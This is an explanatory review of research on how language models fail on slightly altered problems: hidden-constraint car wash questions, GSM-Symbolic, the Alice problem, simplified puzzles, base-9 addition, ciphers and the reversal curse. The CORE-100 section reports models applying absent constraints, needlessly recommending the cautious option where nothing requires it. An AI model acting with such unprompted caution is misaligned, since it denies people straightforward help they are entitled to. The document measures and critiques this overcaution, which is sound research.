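The viral question was thus an example of the hardest kind, and a poor guide to how models handle hidden constraints in general. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of the presence questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got only 57.8%, so Hay's point about thinking explains at most part of the failures. The strength of the cue mattered here too. In 19 scenarios, each written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash 50 meters from the front door, to 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

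HOB also contains versions without the constraint, on which average accuracy was lower, at 73.9%. This suggested that some models got the basic scenarios right by always choosing the cautious option. But the evidence was weak because the two versions differed in much more than the constraint. Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, only 4 were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

The grading was also a weakness. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 use a rubric that mentioned the constraint to grade answers to questions that lacked it. GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

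### One hundred minimal pairs

For their third experiment, Li and colleagues wrote a new set, CORE-100, made of 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second. The model chooses between two labeled options, so no grader is needed. Let p_A be the share of runs in which it picks the cautious option when the constraint is active, and p_R the same share when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

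S = p_A − p_R

A model that follows the constraint perfectly has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always recommends driving gets every active question right, but its selectivity is S = 1 − 1 = 0. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of runs with the constraint and in 31% without it, so S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table shows results for some of the ten models, and its last column covers the 16 scenarios of the car wash type.

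| | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

(Li and colleagues calculated S before rounding, which is why DeepSeek V4 Pro has 0.876 and not 0.87.)

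All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. The usual measure, which scores only the active questions, therefore overstated their accuracy on the pairs by half the difference between the two error rates. For GPT-5.4, that is (0.31 − 0.08) / 2, or about 0.11. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it ranked first on the usual measure, but it fell to fourth when the versions without the constraint were also counted.

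On these pairs, the better models rarely overlooked hidden constraints, although the earlier tests had suggested that models do. They were more often cautious without a reason. Presence constraints, the kind in the car wash question, remained an exception. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose to drive in only 46% of runs.

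Leaving the car at home when the errand requires it is a more serious error than driving unnecessarily, because only the first prevents the errand from getting done. Selectivity weights both errors equally. This is appropriate for testing whether a model's answer follows the constraint, but it makes S a poor measure of how much harm the advice would do. Some needless caution may even reflect preference, since one in ten human ratings also favored the cautious option when nothing required it.

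### The human raters' score

The human raters scored 0.867, higher than nine of the ten models. They were 22 trained volunteers, paid 35 dollars an hour and under no pressure to hurry, and they chose correctly in 96.5% of the ratings where a constraint applied. Of Rapidata's 10,000 participants, 71.5% answered their one question correctly. The gap suggests that people do much better on this kind of problem when they are paying attention, but it does not measure the effect of working conditions, because the two groups saw different questions.

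However, the raters' score is inflated because their answers also decided which scenarios went into the test. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the preferred action in each version, so scenarios that divided people could not lower the human score. Under this rule, the raters' p_A is at least 0.8 and their p_R is at most 0.2, so their selectivity must be at least 0.6. The rule sets no minimum for the models.

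The raters also saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had judged before. Their selectivity was 0.80 on the 54 scenarios that passed in the first round and above 0.9 on those that passed later. A new group of people might score below several of the models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the raters means little until someone tests such a group.

The car wash question seems to be missing from CORE-100. Its HOB identifier appears on a list of 15 candidates that Li and colleagues dropped because they failed the raters' checks even after a rewrite. Those checks covered how natural a text sounded as well as whether people agreed on the answer, so the exclusion does not prove that the question is ambiguous. It is still a reason to base conclusions on the larger set rather than on the viral question.

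### Fixes that look better than they are

Jo's studies counted only how often the model answered "drive", so they could not show whether a prompt drew attention to the car or made driving more attractive in general. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both versions of their scenarios. They asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps, the last of which resembles the task line in STAR. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable gain. DeepSeek R1 improved by 0.04 when asked to break the goal into steps.

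Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's score on HOB by nine points, but on the minimal pairs it barely changed accuracy on the active questions and made needless caution more common. This does not overturn Jo's result, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already answered most of the active questions correctly and had little room to improve, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started from zero on the car wash question.

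A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, made performance substantially worse. DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints much more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its results on questions where the constraint was active barely changed, so a test without the second version of each question would have missed the problem.

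Stating the constraint outright worked better for the models that tended to overlook it. Adding a clause such as one saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the active questions from 0.80 to 0.97. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the color of the couch's cover, made no difference.

### Impossible requests and the newest models

In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues studied what they call salience bias in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, extending the idea from choices between two options to impossible requests. They wrote 1,145 everyday questions that contain an impossibility, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. The questions also included prices, distances and times, an average of six numbers per question, that could lead a model to start calculating. A model succeeded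 if it pointed out the impossibility early and did not do the pointless work. Models succeeded less often on questions with more numbers.

The study includes newer models than the other studies. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%.

Wu and colleagues point out that these figures are not estimates of how often models fail in everyday use. They kept a question only if a strong model had failed it, and they rewrote questions that models handled too easily. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models they used for this selection. The scoring was also strict, since a model failed if it noticed the problem but still made the plan. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on the minimal pairs, scored only 14.4% here. In a third of its replies,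 it recognised the impossibility but made the plan anyway. The share of replies that never raised an objection is a cleaner measure of overlooking the problem. It was 31.1% for Opus 4.7 and 32.4% for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so nobody knows how many adults would also fail them.

They conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it. To test this, they took replies in which four models had noticed the problem and complied anyway, and reworded the prompts. When the new prompt revealed the trap or asked only about the relevant fact, over 90% of these failures disappeared. This agrees with the result of Jo's follow-up question about the car, but it covers only cases in which the model had already shown that it knew, not replies that raised no objection. A general instruction to check first whether a task is feasible also raised scores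 substantially, but every task in the set was impossible, so the test could not show whether the same instruction makes models reject reasonable requests.

According to Danilevsky, the original question, like other publicized errors, is no longer a useful test because models have learned the answer. Models still differed on new questions of the same kind in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 presence scenarios in CORE-100 right on every run, while GPT-5.4 chose correctly in fewer than half of its runs. None of these studies covers models released since then.

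## Experiments that change a familiar problem slightly

The car wash pairs were new questions, but most studies of brittleness make a small change to an old one, such as a school exercise or a famous puzzle that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Researchers swap the names, replace the numbers, reword the text, add an irrelevant sentence or alter the detail that made the puzzle hard. A model that understood the original should do about as well on the new version, or better if the change made the problem easier, but in most of these studies scores fall.

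Three explanations are common when a model does worse on the changed version of a problem. The model may have memorized the answer to the original, the added material may have distracted it, or the new version may be harder. If the new version is harder, the worse result is not evidence of brittleness, because people would do worse on it too.

### Grade-school problems with new names and numbers

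In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Every model except OpenAI's o1 models always produced the most probable next token. So when one of these models solved one version of a question and failed another, the change in the text was the cause rather than random sampling.

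The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The last two columns cover harder versions with two extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant clause.

| | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
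| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of new questions. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

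The extra conditions are weak evidence for that view because they add steps, and a pupil would also make more mistakes on a problem with more steps. In one original question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. The harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the answer becomes 0.75 × (6 + 7.5 + 10.5) = $18.

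### Whether the fall is real

The drops in the second column are less certain than they look, because a score on 100 questions is only an estimate. If a model can solve a share *p* of such questions, its score on *n* of them typically misses *p* by about one standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Gemma2-27B scored 92% on the original problems, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Its fall to 88.3% on the changed versions is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the original score as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that the test should allow for error in both scores. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant if it did.

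They defend their conclusion by looking at single questions instead of averages. Someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the characters are called, and someone who does not should fail every time. Gemma2-9B solved some versions of a question but not others when only the names had changed. This is a fair reply, since a model can be inconsistent in this way even if its average stays the same. The inconsistency shows that the model is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model cannot reason.

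Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all open-weight, with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers *n* in each question:

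*γ* = Σ log₁₀ *n*

Replacing 44 with 440, for example, raises *γ* by one. After controlling for *γ*, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. Part of the reported brittleness was therefore probably due to the problems being harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this objection and argued that the models could handle numbers of that size. Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but the model's score fell by eight. Arithmetic errors therefore explain only part of the drop, although larger numbers could also disrupt other steps of a solution.

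For five of the eight models, the change was no longer statistically significant under any of four other prompt formats. In two of these formats, the model wrote a short program and the computer did the arithmetic. These results suggest that the original format contributed to the problem. However, a study with only 100 templates can easily miss a drop of a few points, so they do not show that the models were robust.

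### The kiwi problem

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

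Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. Models may instead assume, as people often do, that a questioner mentions a fact for a reason. Some of the clauses make this assumption natural. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini compared only the items left after the donation and answered $39, as a pupil might well do.

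Other errors are harder to excuse. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the model has to work out what he should pay now. The question also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, so it calculated last year's bill instead.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. Scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added clause a reasonable solver might take into account, which left 117. On these, the models scored at most two points lower with the clause than without it, and no difference was statistically significant.

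GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so its recovery must come from the choice of clauses, not from a better model. This supports the view that ambiguity caused much of the original fall.

The weakness of this result is that a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were ambiguous. If models share a tendency to use irrelevant facts, GPT-5.5 would remove the clauses that mislead the others. The post defends subtracting unusually small apricots, which is similar to the kiwi error. A second audit by Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were again close to zero, but Opus 4.6 is also a language model. Human readers would have to judge the clauses to check whether the models share this tendency.

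### How many sisters Alice's brother has

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem with trivial arithmetic. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. His sisters are Alice's *M* sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is *M* + 1, regardless of *N*.

They wrote four versions with no number above seven and gave each to GPT-4 60 times. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother (answer five), but almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers (answer two). With 60 runs, the standard error is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The pattern was the same whether the prompt asked for careful thinking or only the answer.

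To find out which part of the task caused the trouble, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the family and changed the question.

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | Adding brothers and sisters |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | Seeing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |
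| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | *M* + 1 | Counting Alice among her brother's sisters |

Models did well on the first three questions, which rules out trouble with reading the text, simple addition or family words. The third question is the most informative control because it has the same answer as the original and also includes an irrelevant number of brothers. Distraction by that number therefore cannot by itself explain the failures. The models could do each step but did not reliably combine them.

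The four versions differ in their numbers and also in their order, with two mentioning the brothers first and two the sisters, so the comparison does not show which feature affected GPT-4's answers.

Nezhurina and colleagues describe the problem as easy for humans. A hurried adult might forget to count Alice, but would presumably make the same mistake whether she had one sister or four. An error that appears with some numbers and not others is therefore a better candidate for a non-human failure than the wrong answer itself.

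The errors were also hard to correct. Wrong answers clustered on the same number, so taking the most common of many replies did not help. Models often gave confident explanations for wrong answers and failed to fix them when asked to check. But when the larger models were right, their written reasoning was usually right too. Nezhurina and colleagues do not claim that the models cannot reason at all. The accuracy of the reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also varied widely between versions of the problem.

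### Famous puzzles made trivial

Making a famous puzzle easier is a cleaner test of memory, because added difficulty can't explain a lower score. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes 97 puzzles that are common on the internet easier. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The question is whether all of them can end up the same color.

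The chameleons cannot all become the same color. Each meeting takes one chameleon from two of the groups and adds two to the third. Subtracting one and adding two have the same effect on the remainder after division by three, so all three remainders change by the same amount. They start at 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ, and no two groups can ever be equal in size. For only one color to remain, the other two groups would both have to be zero.

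Malek and colleagues changed a number in the chameleon puzzle from 13 to 15, so that there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. These can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become one color, but only after working through an argument about remainders. That argument shows that the old proof of impossibility no longer applies, but it doesn't show how the chameleons could become one color.

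Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Annotators also checked solutions from eight of the models for material that belonged to the original puzzle. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 answered wrongly by giving almost exactly the solution to the original.

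As a control, Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the easy puzzles a new setting but kept the logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. If a model fails the easy puzzle only because the puzzle resembles the famous one, it should do better when the setting changes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these 64 puzzles.

| | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
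|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, which is good evidence that memory of the originals caused some of the failures. The individual gains are uncertain. For example, o3's gain of five points comes from only three puzzles. Most models also still scored lower than on the originals, even though the disguised puzzles were meant to be obvious. The models may have recognized some puzzles despite the disguise, or memory may have inflated their scores on the originals. On this subset, o3 did no worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones.

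Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report lower scores on the 149 variants of their 25 puzzles. o3 answered 59.7% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one variant, someone has to measure out four liters with jugs, but one jug already contains four liters. The correct number of pours is zero, but a model answered one.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous questions, but some poorly worded ones remain, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. In a classic puzzle, three ants on a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. Claude said it read the phrase as picking a random direction and answered 3/4. In another item, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet. The official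 explanation is that the dog is bald, and the answer that the river is frozen counts as wrong.

### Reworded exam questions

Memorization can also raise models' scores on ordinary exams. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs that models had seen the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, during training. For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and a version that described people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models, none from 2026, averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

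The indirect versions do not isolate memory, because the reader must also work out which person or event a description refers to, which makes the question harder. The paraphrases are a fairer test, but Reddy M and Karmakar do not describe any human check that GPT-4o had preserved the meaning. GPT-4o scored nine points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals.

The data also show signs of errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is implausible for a strong reasoning model and may mean that the software misread its answers. The average drop on the indirect versions is 7.0 points when calculated by model but 11.5 when calculated by subject, although both averages should cover the same answers.

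Reddy M and Karmakar searched more directly for memorized questions. They hid one wrong option from each of 513 questions and asked the models to restore it. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question unless the options follow an obvious pattern. In a separate task, the models correctly filled in a word missing from the question 47.4% of the time, but a good reader can often guess such a word from context. Their main finding, that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorization, combines this task with partial matches on the first one, so it is probably much too high.

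### Controls that separate the readings

Each reading of a fall predicts something different, which makes it possible to test them.

| Reading | What it predicts | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | The model gives the old answer and recovers when the problem looks unfamiliar | The same logic in a new setting |
| Distraction | The model uses the added fact and recovers without it | Clauses that human readers agree are irrelevant |
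| Harder problem | Errors increase with the size of the numbers or the number of steps, for people too | Matched numbers, and human scores on both versions |

By these standards, the easy puzzles are the best evidence for memorized answers, since models repeated old solutions and improved in a new setting. The kiwi results show that added facts can mislead models, but not how often a careful person would also use those facts. Difficulty and chance explain a good part of the drop in accuracy on the problems with new names and numbers. The Alice problem fits none of the three readings well. Its numbers are tiny, and the girls question controls for distraction. A single memorized answer would be right for one version and wrong for the others, but when the larger models answered correctly, their reasoning was usually correct too, which is evidence against recall. An unreliable reasoning step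 is a more likely cause.

Putting a familiar problem in a new setting can make it harder to recognize, but the same method still solves it. Changing the rules, for example by asking for sums in base 9, is a stricter test of whether a model can apply what it has learned.

None of the scores above come from people. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a new name would not confuse a pupil who understood the math, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that models do worse than humans on altered puzzles, but neither group reports human scores. People can also miss a change to something familiar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. Someone who knows the chameleon puzzle by heart might answer "no" without noticing the new number. Trained raters judged both versions of each scenario in the car wash pairs, so comparing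 people and models this way is feasible.

There is also little evidence about the newest models. Of the experiments in this section, only the repeat of the kiwi test included a model released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, and it found no reliable drop in accuracy once the ambiguous clauses were removed. The newest models in the puzzle studies date from 2025. Reasoning models generally did better than others in those studies, and o3 nearly closed the gap on easy puzzles, so newer models may well have closed it. The studies of Alice's family and of reworded exam questions don't show whether a 2026 reasoning model would still fail those tests.

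## Experiments that separate recall from understanding

A model can solve a reworded puzzle by recognizing the type of problem and recalling a method that usually works. To find out whether it has learned more, researchers have built two-part tests in which a person who knows the relevant rule, fact or concept should pass both parts. A pupil who understands carrying can add in base 9 as well as in base 10, and someone who knows who composed an opera can name either the composer or the opera when given the other. A model that passes only one part has probably learned something narrower than the person has.

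Most of the best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and concern older models such as GPT-4 and o1-preview, so they are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often current models fail.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did fairly well and changed a rule in each. They describe a task as a function of an input *x* and a "world" *w*, the conditions under which someone performs it:

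*y* = *f*_w(*x*)

An ordinary test gives the model a new input, *x*, under the usual conditions, *w*. A counterfactual task keeps the same kind of input but changes *w*. In an addition problem, for example, *x* is the pair of numbers and *w* is the number base.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and the columns are worth 1, 9 and 81. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. Adding 7 and 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 makes nine again, so the solver writes another 0 and carries 1, giving 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 in base 9 is 25, 62 is 56, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9.

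Wu and colleagues had each model add 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in each base, choosing problems whose answers differ from those in base 10. The table shows the percentage GPT-4 got right when told to think step by step, first without worked examples and then with 16. For the last column, the model had to name the number that comes after a given one, to check that it understood the base.

| Base | No examples | 16 examples | Next number |
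|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

Misunderstanding the instructions can't account for the whole drop in base 9. Half the items in the check required a carry, so even if all of GPT-4's errors fell on those items, it carried correctly 80% of the time. A sum with two carries would then be right about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, but GPT-4 scored 38.6%.

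Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both appear more often in text. This result is the main evidence that familiarity matters. However, the worked examples closed most of the gap in base 9. Either GPT-4 already had much of the ability and instructions alone didn't bring it out, or it learned the procedure from the 16 examples, which would also be respectable generalization.

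Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell less with longer numbers in base 10 than in other bases, and they suggest that the model had memorized base-10 sums. With four digits, it scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. But errors accumulating across columns are enough to explain the fall in base 9. The model scored 38.6% on two-digit sums in base 9, which implies about 62% accuracy per column if it gets each column right independently, and 0.62 to the fourth power is about 0.15. A procedure that makes more errors per column loses accuracy faster as numbers get longer, whatever causes the errors.

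GPT-4 also did worse on other tasks when their usual assumptions were changed. It judged whether a four-move chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy on a normal board. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could state all the new positions. In a version of the Python programming language that counts list items from one instead of zero, its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. On logic problems with premises that contradict common sense, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

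Some of the changed tasks may also be harder for people. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a person used to base 10 would be slow and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues expect that people could still do these tasks given enough time, but they did not test any people. They also reject the idea that a model must be either reasoning or reciting. GPT-4 usually beat chance under the new rules, and models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the changed ones, so at least part of the skill carried over.

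### Ciphers and the task that shaped the model

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where language models would fail by starting from the task the models were trained on, whereas most tests start from abilities that matter in people. They argue that a system's strengths and errors reflect the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely on buried seeds much less. People suffer back pain partly because their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. For language models, the problem is autoregression, or predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expect traces of it, the "embers", even when a user's request has nothing to do with likely words.

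One prediction is that models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. Another is that they will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the question has only one possible answer. The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | question) ∝ *P*(question | answer) × *P*(answer)

In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and how ordinary a message is should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the first factor is imperfect and gives some probability to messages that are almost right, so the second factor can lead the model to choose a more ordinary sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it computed the two factors separately, not that models actually do so.

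Shift ciphers test both predictions. They move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How" into "Ipx". The three most common shifts in a large collection of web text are 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers; three, which Julius Caesar used; and one, which is a natural choice for explaining the idea. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift they had used, gave it an example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from news articles at each of the 25 shifts.

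GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of one, 76% at three and about 50% at 13. At every other shift it scored below 3%, including 2% at a shift of two. Anyone who can move letters back by one place and by three can also move them back by two, so difficulty does not explain the result. How often each shift appears in the web text explains most of it, but not all. A shift of 13 is by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 did better at one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from the web text.

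Another experiment kept the cipher's shift at 13 and varied the message. Words in the news sentences were replaced with unlikely ones and then shuffled, producing strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's decoding accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the altered ones.

People decoding in a hurry also guess words from context, so they would probably make more mistakes on the shuffled strings too. But when GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." People would not make this kind of error, because miscounting letters produces gibberish rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

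GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, which suggests that it knew their letters even though it reads tokens. It put words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy, but managed only 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%. GPT-4 could therefore sort in reverse, but was much worse at it when reverse order was uncommon.

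McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones. They asked the models to answer directly, and expected scores to rise if the models wrote out their steps first. OpenAI's first reasoning model was therefore an obvious one to test next.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview had largely overcome the problem with rare tasks. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1-preview's accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the shift cipher, it ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely.

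Scores close to 100% can hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues also made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with the letter *i*, o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In shift ciphers, it decoded ordinary sentences about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, but did better at 13 when the sentences were less likely. It also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from words' second letters than from their first letters, although it got almost all of both right. Reasoning had reduced the effects that McCoy and colleagues predicted but had not removed them.

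These numbers are not a reliable guide to the reasoning models of 2026, which have had much more training on problems with checkable answers. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to shift the letters, which works equally well at any shift. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding a component of this kind.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is the trouble models have inferring "B is A" from "A is B", and it concerns facts instead of procedures. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented celebrities to ensure that the models had not already seen a fact in the other order. These included Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies".

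"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 further on facts that each linked a person's name to a description. Thirty facts put the name first and 30 others put the description first, and each fact came in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such statements can be turned around. The paper then tested the model with questions about the people, worded in ways it had not seen.

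| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros are more surprising. To check whether the model had learned something too weak to show up in its answers, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability it gave the right name after the description with the probability it gave a random name from the set. They found no significant difference across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs for each. More data, larger models and other training settings did not help.

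Their explanation starts from a single training step. When the model reads "A is B", it has to predict B from A, and training changes the weights to make B more probable after A. This may alter the model's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. The step doesn't reward adding information about A to the representation of B, because the model does not have to predict A from B. The step therefore raises *P*(B | A) without changing *P*(A | B).

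Berglund and colleagues sketch this mechanism without demonstrating it, but they cite a study that supports it. In that study, which estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output, examples with A before B influenced the prediction of B from A far more than examples with B before A did.

When "A is B" appears in the prompt, models can easily infer that B is A, so they can apply the logic of identity. However, they cannot recall a fact learned in training as "A is B" when given only B.

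A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it succeeded for only 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. (A caption in the same paper gives 28%.) For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

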